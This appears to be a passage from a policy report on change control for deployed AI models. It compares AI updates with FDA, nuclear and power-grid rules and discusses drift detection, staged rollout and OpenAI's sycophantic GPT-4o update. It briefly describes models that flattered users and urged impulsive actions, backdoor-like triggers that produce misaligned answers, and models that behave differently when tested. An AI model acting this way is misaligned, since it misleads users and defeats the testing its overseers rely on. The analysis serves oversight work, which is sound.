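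In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommended that a plan contain three parts. The description of modifications specifies the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The current version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts.

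A company that makes software for finding suspicious moles in photographs might plan to retrain it every six months on pictures from new clinics, and to release each version only if it misses no more melanomas than the approved one. The FDA would review the retraining method and the pass mark once. If a version failed the test, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to make the software diagnose rashes, unless the plan included that change.

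The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. Some manufacturers win approval by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA guards against gradual drift by requiring them to compare theirs with the version that existed before any changes under that plan.

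Pre-approval appeals to AI developers because the review happens before anyone is in a hurry. A developer could settle in advance which tests a model must pass before the company reduces its numerical precision, and an outside reviewer would have time to examine those tests. A plan for "a more helpful personality" would be much harder to write, because nobody can define the pass mark. The FDA also expects a medical device's test data to represent the patients it is intended for, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a test set to represent them all. Pre-approval is therefore best suited to narrow, repeated updates with a measurable result, which would also be the most tedious to review individually.

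### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose a test designed for AI. They want to replace terms such as "material change", which existing frameworks rarely define, with three kinds of trigger that lead to different duties.

A capability trigger is the most serious kind and requires the developer to repeat the full evaluation. It applies when an update moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes which requests the model refuses in a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability.

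A drift trigger applies when the model's behaviour shifts by more than a set amount across a large collection of prompts, even if no capability has changed. For example, the model might less often return data in the format a deployer's software expects. When this trigger applies, the developer must update its documentation.

A component trigger applies when the developer changes a part of the deployed system outside the weights: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, the computation allowed for each answer, or the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes). The developer must record and disclose the change within a fixed period.

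The component trigger comes closest to OSHA's rule because it doesn't require anyone to judge an update's effects. An engineer knows, for example, whether she has edited the system prompt. The trigger would have applied to OpenAI's reduction of thinking time in January 2026, however important anyone thought the change was. But it leads only to disclosure, which may come after the update. Disclosure might have helped somebody notice the effect on the Extended setting sooner, but the trigger would not have required anyone to check that setting beforehand.

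The other two triggers depend on measurement. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that, as with any evaluation set, developers may optimise for the tests while the model's behaviour changes in ways the tests miss. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they leave open which behaviours should count. In the emergent misalignment experiments, coding tests alone would have shown that the model wrote insecure code but would have missed its statements about enslaving humanity.

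The list of components also leaves out the weights and their numerical precision. A developer could therefore retrain a model and disclose nothing, as long as the measured shifts stayed below the thresholds. This is odd, because the evidence for unforeseen effects is strongest for retraining. Adding both to the list would close the gap and require little extra work.

### What developers must do now

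The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed requirements, which cover the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A developer that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each such model, setting out the model's risks and why they are acceptable. The developer must update the report when something undermines that reasoning, such as further post-training, access to additional tools, more computation per answer, a material change in how the model is used, or a serious incident or near miss.

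If the reason for updating the report is a deliberate change, the developer must complete both a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. Industrial plants follow the same order, reviewing a change before start-up. The list of examples also covers more than the model's weights, which partly answers Abraham and Bucknall's complaint that governance concentrates on the model layer. However, it does not include a looser classifier or an edited system prompt, which would count only if its effect was material.

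The AI Office does not have to approve the update, but the developer must send the Office the new report within five business days of confirming it. The developer can send it up to 15 business days later if it has provided an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the developer must also submit an updated report every six months, with some exceptions.

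Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the EU AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from 2 August 2026.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which describes how the company applies the Code, states one of the Code's exceptions more loosely. Under the Code, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools and setting allow it to do. OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities, and requires that they have not "materially" changed. A model that had become hostile through careless fine-tuning might be no more capable than before, in which case it would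 meet OpenAI's condition for skipping the update but not the Code's.

OpenAI's framework also omits the requirement to finish the report before releasing a deliberate change. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI may well follow the stricter wording in practice. The company may also run lighter evaluations "from time to time", for instance when it releases an updated model, to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

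The same document has a stricter procedure for changes to itself. It lists who may propose a change and puts the legal department in charge of the process. Material changes go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland, and OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days. The document refers readers to OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework for approval of a model's deployment.

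California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model qualifies. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets this law, but the framework neither defines the phrase nor sets a threshold for it. The grounds it lists for updating a report apply to models subject to the EU AI Act. The NRC had to rewrite its rule in 1999 because operators were applying its criteria inconsistently, and letting each company interpret "substantially modified" for itself risks the same inconsistency.

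New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's law in most respects and is due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give a federal institute access to major new models before release. That testing is voluntary, and most updates to a model already in service would not count as "major new" models.

### Five updates under three tests

Suppose a developer runs a general-purpose chatbot and plans five updates in the same month. It will add a line to the system prompt asking for a warmer tone. It will halve the numerical precision of the weights to save money. It will retrain the model with a new reward signal based on users' ratings. It will loosen a classifier that blocks questions about dangerous biology, because students keep complaining about refusals. And it will add a tool that lets the model send email from a user's account.

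For the nuclear test, suppose also that the developer has written a safety analysis covering the misuse of biology and bad advice to people in distress, and that there is a regulator who can give permission.

| Update | Plant test: is it a replacement in kind? | Nuclear test: does it need permission? | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt line | No | Probably not | Component |
| Lower numerical precision | No, unless the specification is a set of test scores | Only if tests show more than a minimal loss of safety | None, unless measurements cross a threshold |
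| New reward signal | No | Yes | None, unless measurements cross a threshold |
| Looser classifier | No | Yes, unless the added risk is minimal | Component, and probably capability |
| New email tool | No | Yes | Component, and possibly capability |

Under the plant test, nearly every update needs review, but OSHA's rule lets the plant decide how deep each review goes. For the system prompt, two people might spend half an hour on the five questions and try the new line on a few hundred conversations, including some with users in distress. The developer could also adopt OSHA's other exemption, for adjustments within written limits, and define in advance how far the classifier's threshold can move without a review.

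The nuclear test separates the five updates best. The email tool makes a new type of accident possible because the model could send a private document to the wrong person. The classifier is a safeguard, and loosening it makes an accident already covered by the analysis more likely. Changing the reward signal needs permission because nobody can rule out a new kind of failure in advance, as the experiments on narrow training showed. The system prompt line probably doesn't change a safety function, but deleting an instruction about suicide would.

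Lowering a model's precision is the hardest update to classify. The developer intends no change in behaviour, and most users may not notice any. But the developer ran its safety tests at the higher precision, so the update affects "an evaluation that demonstrates that intended functions will be accomplished", in the words of the eCFR definition of a change. The developer would have to rerun the tests before it could answer the questions. This update suits a plan approved in advance, because the developer will repeat it with every new model and the pass marks can stay the same.

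The most surprising result of the triggers is that a warmer tone always requires disclosure, while retraining on users' ratings requires it only if the measurements cross a threshold. If weights and precision were added to the list of components, the developer would have to disclose all five, but still would not have to review the reward signal in advance unless its own tests found a problem.

Existing rules would be less strict about the same updates than the nuclear test. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to assess the reward signal and the email tool before release if it judged their effects material, and then report to the AI Office. In California, it would have to publish a report if it considered the model substantially modified. Neither regime would require anyone outside the company to approve any of the five updates.

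## Frozen configurations and fixed model versions

To judge an update, a reviewer has to know what was running before it and be confident that nobody has altered that system since. Plants get both from the baseline. Freezing a configuration means that nobody may depart from the baseline without authorisation. A frozen plant can still change, but every change should be recorded, so an unrecorded one is a warning sign.

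### What the power grid's standard freezes

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, and a US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves them. One of them, CIP-010, covers changes to the computers that the grid depends on. NERC's draft of its next version, NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), shows the old text alongside the new. Under the old text, CIP-010-4, a utility's baseline for its more important systems records five things:

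- the operating system and its version, or the firmware if there is no operating system;
- any commercial or open-source software that someone has deliberately installed, with its version;
- any custom software;
- the network ports through which other machines can reach the computer;
- the security patches applied.

The utility must authorise and document every departure from this list and update the baseline within 30 days. Before a change, it works out which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards it checks that they still work. For the most critical systems, it must also test the change first, where technically feasible, and record how the test environment differs from the real one.

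The utility compares its most critical systems with their baselines at least every 35 days and investigates any unauthorised difference. Suppose a contractor opens a network port on a control-centre server to make a repair easier and forgets to close it. The server runs as before, so nobody notices. The next comparison reveals the open port because it is not in the baseline.

CIP-010-4 is still in force, but its successor, CIP-010-5, drops the list. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the new version in March. According to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2028, although utilities may adopt it early. It requires a utility to authorise any change that alters how its security controls behave, whichever component the change affects.

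NERC made the change because of virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that software can create, move, clone or delete them at any time, so an inventory of individual devices no longer describes the system well. Energy Central's *Why do we need to replace NERC CIP-010 R1?* also criticizes the old rule, arguing that utilities spend heavily on documenting compliance and gain little security from it.

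CIP-010-5 covers changes to the master image from which a utility creates its virtual machines. An AI developer runs many copies of a model on many servers, so it could likewise keep its baseline in one approved master configuration and start every server from it. That configuration would contain the weights, precision, system prompt, classifiers and routing rules.

The move from listing components to judging effects suits AI less well. The experiments on narrow training showed that nobody can check a language model's behaviour as completely as an engineer can check whether a firewall still blocks a port, so an AI baseline still needs a list of components.

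### What a snapshot leaves open

A snapshot identifier gives the deployer roughly one item on that list, the version of the weights the developer says it is serving. The rest of the deployed system can change while the identifier stays the same.

Numerical precision can differ between inference hosts, which are companies that run models, often other developers' models, on their own servers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compact number format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Classifiers can differ too. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have.

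Fixing the model version still leaves the system prompt open to change, and that change may be unauthorised. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI or its staff blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A record of the weights would not have revealed the changes, but comparing the running prompt with an approved copy often enough would have caught all three.

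Deployers who use an API can keep their own system prompt, retrieval documents and choice of connected tools fixed. They usually cannot fix the precision, the developer's classifiers, the routing or the hardware. Even the weights stay available only until the developer retires the snapshot, which "Consent of those who depend on the model" discusses.

An alias fixes even less, because the provider can change the model behind it. DeepSeek has offered deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A deployer could have tested its product carefully in the first month and been running a different model by the second year without changing any code.

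The deployer's own change control may miss this, because nobody inside the organisation has changed anything. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's new model version also invalidates any baseline of normal behaviour recorded under the old one. Its remedy is to suspend the affected agent, discard the baseline, build a new one and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. The deployer can do this only if it knows that the model has changed.

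### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, scores nine developers on how much they reveal about such changes. It also scores seven inference hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

The scorecard has 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement policies, links between safety evaluations and served models, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Hosts get four questions of their own. A single rater answered them from public documents and ordinary API access, and used archived web pages to reconstruct earlier documentation. The rater recorded a source and a quotation for each score. When every developer scored zero on a question, the rater searched for a counterexample.

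Out of a possible 37 points, OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8. Two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did. The average was 16.4 points. Six of the hosts scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

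| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that deployers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
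| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but mostly for launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

The zero in the last row matters most for change control. Suppose an auditor wants to repeat a safety test from OpenAI's GPT-5 report. The report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The auditor can't determine from public information whether the dated snapshot is the model OpenAI tested. If the auditor gets a worse result, the cause could be a changed model, a different model or a different test.

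Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It says it ran the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. But some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures do not describe the product on sale. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the API is serving the snapshot Anthropic named.

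Replicate partly solves this by labeling each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from its files. Changing a single bit of a file produces a different hash, so an evaluator who notes the hash can later request the same version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. A developer of a secret model could publish hashes of its weights, system prompt and classifiers with each safety report, since a hash does not reveal the contents. An inspector with access to the servers could then check the deployed files against those hashes. Abraham and Bucknall take Replicate's system as proof that fixed, identifiable versions are technically feasible.

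The scorecard measures what developers disclose, so a developer with excellent internal records could still score low. The scores also depend on one person's judgement. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, and nobody has measured how closely two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, which made some of its answers hard to check. A second rater might well score a company a few points higher or lower. The finding that no outsider can match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute it and the search found none.

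### Evidence that served models drift

Missing records matter more because served models change. The best-known evidence of this is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 per cent in March 2023 to 10 per cent in June.

Critics replied that formatting caused much of the drop. The later model tended to wrap its code in markup for display, and the test counted an answer as a failure unless it ran exactly as written. The model may have been no worse at programming, but a deployer whose software ran the answers automatically would still have had a broken product.

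The study is also weaker evidence of silent drift than its reputation suggests. Chishti and colleagues write that the drop occurred without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues note that Chen's team compared explicitly different versions. The result shows that an update can break a deployer's product, but not that a snapshot changes after its release.

Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 bear more directly on that question. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. According to the company's incident notice, quoted in Willison (2025), one fault degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests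 from 26 August to 5 September.

The first fault became much worse because of a change that few people would call a model update. According to readers' quotations from Anthropic's report, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routine adjustment on 29 August to how the company spread work across its servers sent more short requests to servers meant for very long ones. In the worst hour, two days later, this misrouting affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

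In a passage of the report that Willison quotes, Anthropic blames infrastructure bugs alone and says it never lowers quality to cope with heavy use. If that is right, the service got worse while Anthropic was trying to keep it constant. Selecting a fixed snapshot would not have protected a deployer. Anthropic also admitted that it took too long to notice the problems, so its monitoring evidently did not do what the grid's 35-day check does. Such monitoring is harder than it sounds because Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes.

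More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut the Extended thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, changing the model but not its name. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten frontier models on moral dilemmas and recorded a case of behaviour drifting under an unchanged identifier. Huang treats the date of a test as part of the system being measured. Chishti and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a test the next. They suspected an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times through a web page, so chance could explain the difference.

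### How outsiders detect a change

Separating drift from chance takes statistics. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap method that uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer.

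The method, log-probability tracking, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It repeats this several times, waits, and collects a second batch. For each of the n tokens that appear in either batch, it averages the log-probability in the first batch (a) and in the second (b). The difference between the batches is the average gap:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

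S is rarely zero even if nothing has changed, because the numbers vary slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. The researchers therefore pool the two batches, shuffle the results into two random groups and recalculate S, repeating this many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

In laboratory tests on small open models, this method detected as little as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that adjusts only a few added parameters was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

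The researchers then checked 189 API endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model at one provider. They flagged a suspected change only when S was large in itself and far above that endpoint's usual range, and they found 37. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be especially stable.

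Most of the endpoints behind that proportion served open-weight models. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, closed-model endpoints changed about 0.3 times each per year and open-weight endpoints about 1.1 times. The researchers detected no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December 2025. A developer can apparently hold a snapshot steady for months, but the test used a one-letter prompt, which would probably miss a new classifier that blocks questions about biology.

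Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return log-probabilities. For the others, outsiders have to compare text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and measure the similarity of any two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. If answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the sources are running different models or running the same model differently.

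With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected reduced precision and hidden watermarks 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from Meta's version more than a different model would have. The test is much less sensitive to very small changes. On Chauvin's benchmark, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the test scored 0.67, compared with 0.92 for log-probability tracking.

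Gao's test works best on open models, such as Meta's, because the published weights provide a reference. For a closed model, an outsider has only earlier answers from the same API. Comparing new answers with those can show that the model has changed, but not that the earlier model was the one in the safety report. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, warns that passing it does not certify that a service is faithfully serving the model it claims to offer.

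A detector also cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to monitor hosts of the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, they detected no changes at the developer's own endpoint, while almost every check of another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm. In December, their monitoring raised an alarm for a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware providers. A plant might well have treated that switch as a replacement in kind, yet it measurably changed the model's answers.

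Parasail's reply was unusually helpful. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details. A utility that finds an unexpected open port can consult its records and question its staff, but an outsider who detects a change in a model can usually do neither. The outsider may also be breaking the terms of service by testing the model.

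### When the model stays the same and the world changes

The risk from a frozen model would still change, because new users bring new problems, deployers connect new tools, and attackers discover prompts that defeat the safeguards. A model that was safe in January could be dangerous in June with its weights unchanged. On this view, freezing the model preserves the wrong thing and may do harm by creating a false sense of security.

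The grid's standard, CIP-010, already requires utilities to look for vulnerabilities in their more important systems at least every 15 months, whether or not anything has changed. The baseline makes the results easier to interpret, because a new weakness in an unchanged system must come from outside it.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends an equivalent for AI. It would test each update on two sets of requests: a permanent set that stays the same and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. For the permanent set, it proposes a simple measure of drift:

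D = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)]

Here g(x) is what the old version does with request x, such as answering, declining or passing it to a human, and h(x) is what the new version does. D is the probability that the two differ. If the versions treat 30 of 1,000 requests differently, D is 3 per cent, and somebody should read those 30, some of which may be improvements. D does not count a changed answer when both versions answer, so *RADE* adds separate checks of correctness.

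A developer could run the same two sets on a frozen model every month. If results on the permanent set hold steady while failures on the fresh set rise, the model has probably stayed the same and its surroundings have changed. Without a frozen version, the developer could not easily tell which had changed. The objection therefore shows that a frozen model still needs further testing, but developers still have reason to keep a baseline. A frozen model also cannot receive a security fix, a problem discussed in "The cost of waiting".

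### Open weights

A deployer can freeze a model completely by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. It can record a hash of the weights, fix the precision and the system prompt, choose the server software and keep the same hardware. The developer then cannot alter or retire the deployer's copy. The deployer has much the same control as a plant operator, and much the same responsibility for checking its own changes.

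A user who rents an open-weight model from a host gives up most of this. The 11 altered Llama endpoints and the 34 suspected changes all involved models with public weights. The published weights helped Gao and colleagues detect the differences but did not stop the hosts from introducing them.

The developer loses control in exchange. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot add a safeguard to their copies or withdraw them, even if it discovers that the model gives useful help with a dangerous weapon. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it may not know who they are, and some may prefer the old version because of the fault. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it. For a model with only modest capabilities, a deployer may reasonably value the permanent freeze more than the possibility of a recall. As the worst possible misuse becomes more serious,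 a hosted snapshot becomes the safer compromise because the developer can still switch it off.

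## Staged rollout and rollback

A developer that keeps the old version of its model can restore it if an update goes wrong. Industrial plants plan how to reverse a change before they make it. They also introduce the change first where a fault would do the least damage.

### How a plant stages a change

Suppose engineers at a refinery with four similar furnaces want to install new software on the controllers that regulate the burners. They first load the software onto spare controllers connected to a simulator, which supplies artificial temperature and pressure readings. They can then simulate a loss of fuel, a jammed valve or a failed sensor, all of which would be dangerous to try on a lit furnace.

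The acceptance test comes next. Engineers list in advance the conditions to be tested and the response each must produce. If the flame goes out, for example, the fuel valve must close within a set number of seconds. The vendor runs the tests at its own factory, and the plant repeats them after installation because its wiring and sensors may differ from the vendor's. A single failed item stops the work, regardless of people's overall opinion of the software.

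After the pre-startup safety review, the plant runs the new software on one furnace and leaves the other three unchanged. The control-room staff take that furnace through a start-up and a shutdown, when some faults first appear, and compare it with the other three. The plant installs the software on those three only after these checks.

The plant also plans how to reverse the change. It keeps a copy of the old software, checks that the copy still loads, decides which readings should trigger a rollback and names the person who can order it. Through this planning, engineers learn early which changes are hard or impossible to undo, such as cutting a pipe. Reloading old software can take them as little as an hour.

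### The nearest steps for an AI model

AI developers follow a similar sequence, though not every update goes through every stage. Staff use the new version first, a small sample of users gets it in an A/B test, selected customers may get early access, and then everyone gets it.

| Plant step | Nearest AI step | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test on an offline copy | Automated tests and replayed conversations | The developer can copy the model exactly but can't copy its users |
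| Acceptance test | Evaluations that can block a launch | Many behaviours have no pass mark |
| One unit before the rest | Staff use, A/B test, limited access | People in the trial may differ from everyone else |
| Defined way back | The previous version, kept ready to run | Users may already have acted on bad answers |

AI developers have an advantage in offline testing because their test copy has the same weights as the model they will release, whereas a simulator only approximates a furnace. But the test doesn't include real users who might return every evening, mention a divorce and act on the reply.

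Shadow deployment can fill part of this gap. The developer sends live requests to both versions but shows users only the old version's answers. Staff can then see how the new version would have replied to real people. The method works well for a single question but badly for a long conversation, because the user's next message responds to the old version's answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

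The GPT-4o update went through several of these steps and still failed. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

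The resulting model did more than pay compliments. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". Their concerns were partly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

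OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease. It chose to launch, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

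OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It said the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, it had not announced it prominently. A user who noticed the change that weekend would have had little help working out the cause.

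OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes invite volunteers to try a version before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

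### Which step was missing and which one failed

OpenAI had no acceptance test for flattery, although its published rules already discouraged sycophancy. A basic test would have been easy to write. Staff could have given both versions of the model a few hundred bad business plans and counted how often each version pointed out the flaw.

OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users first, much as a plant might try a change on one furnace before the rest, but the trial failed because it relied on the wrong measure. Thumbs-up ratings helped to train the update, and they were also among the measures that OpenAI normally uses to judge an A/B test. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a trial whether or not its answers have improved, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

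Expert testing is harder to classify because the testers noticed something, but no rule required anyone to stop because of it. They were a little like the area engineer at Flixborough, who was worried about restarting but did not prevent it. The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because testers may well find harmless updates slightly off too. Under the promised reform, OpenAI would presumably delay some good updates to catch bad ones.

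The rollout also reached everyone in about a day, too fast for anyone to learn from it, and the two days of monitoring came afterwards. If OpenAI had stopped at 5 per cent of users for the weekend, it would have exposed about 25 million people instead of 500 million. It might not have noticed the fault, though, since the first small group of users had not revealed it.

OpenAI's rollback worked. The prompt change served as a temporary repair while staff prepared the full rollback, which replaced it within about two days.

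### How many conversations reveal a fault

A trial can use the right measure and still be too small. Suppose an update causes a certain harm once in every N conversations, at random. The chance that n conversations all pass without it is

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N)

For a 95 per cent chance that the harm appears at least once, the chance that it never appears has to fall to 0.05. If the harm occurs once in N conversations, the trial needs n = N × ln 20 conversations, or about 3N. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the trial therefore needs about 3,000.

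Someone also has to notice the harm, for example because a user complains, a classifier flags the conversation or a reviewer reads it. If only a fraction r of cases are noticed, the trial needs about 3N/r conversations.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe a service with 100 million conversations a day and a trial that covers 1 per cent of them.

| Harm occurs once in | Share of cases recognised | Conversations needed | Length of trial |
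|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 3,000 | About 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300,000 | About 7 hours |
| 100,000 | All | 300,000 | About 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 million | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 million | 300 days |

If the developer stopped this trial after two weeks, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of having recognised the one-in-a-million harm. After general release, the same harm would occur about 100 times a day.

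Even these figures are optimistic, because staff may dismiss a single case as a fluke. To have a 95 per cent chance of recognising at least three cases, they need about 6.3N/r conversations, roughly twice as many. The old version may also cause the same harm less often, so the developer would have to detect an increase. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a standard comparison needs about 23,500 conversations with each version for an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference, even if staff recognise every case.

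With GPT-4o, the difficulty was probably that r, the chance of a bad answer being flagged, was very small. Sycophantic answers cannot have been very rare if staff could see the problem within days, but people who enjoy being flattered do not report it. Adding users therefore helps the developer little. A specific test for flattery raises r with only a few hundred prompts, which makes it much more efficient than a longer trial.

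### Harms that pass through every stage

The formula assumes that each conversation either causes the harm or doesn't, but some harms develop over many conversations. If a lonely person needs three months of nightly conversations to start withdrawing from friends, a two-week trial will contain no such case, however many people take part. To find slow harms, a developer could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after the general release and compare them with users of the new one. This group would serve the same purpose as the three unaltered furnaces. The comparison would mean paying to run both versions and withholding any improvements from the group on the old one.

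Other harms don't appear in a trial because it lacks whatever triggers them. In the experiments on narrow training, one model gave misaligned answers about half the time when a marker appeared in the prompt and almost never without it. An ordinary trial would be unlikely to include the marker. A staff trial may also miss problems because employees of an AI company are probably less likely than the general public to be children, to be in a mental health crisis or to believe everything a chatbot tells them. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem covered in "Hazard review before an update".

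If a staged rollout misses a harm, the full release exposes every user to it at once. A misconfigured furnace at one refinery usually does not affect the refinery next door. Engineers worry more about common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several units that were supposed to be independent. A shared AI service is inherently exposed to such failures because its users all depend on the same model.

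Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to receive dangerous advice about medication each week. If only a clinic with 5,000 patients used the model, there would be about one case every 20 weeks. A service with 500 million weekly users would produce 5,000 cases a week. The people affected might also get the same bad advice if they sought a second opinion from another product built on the same model.

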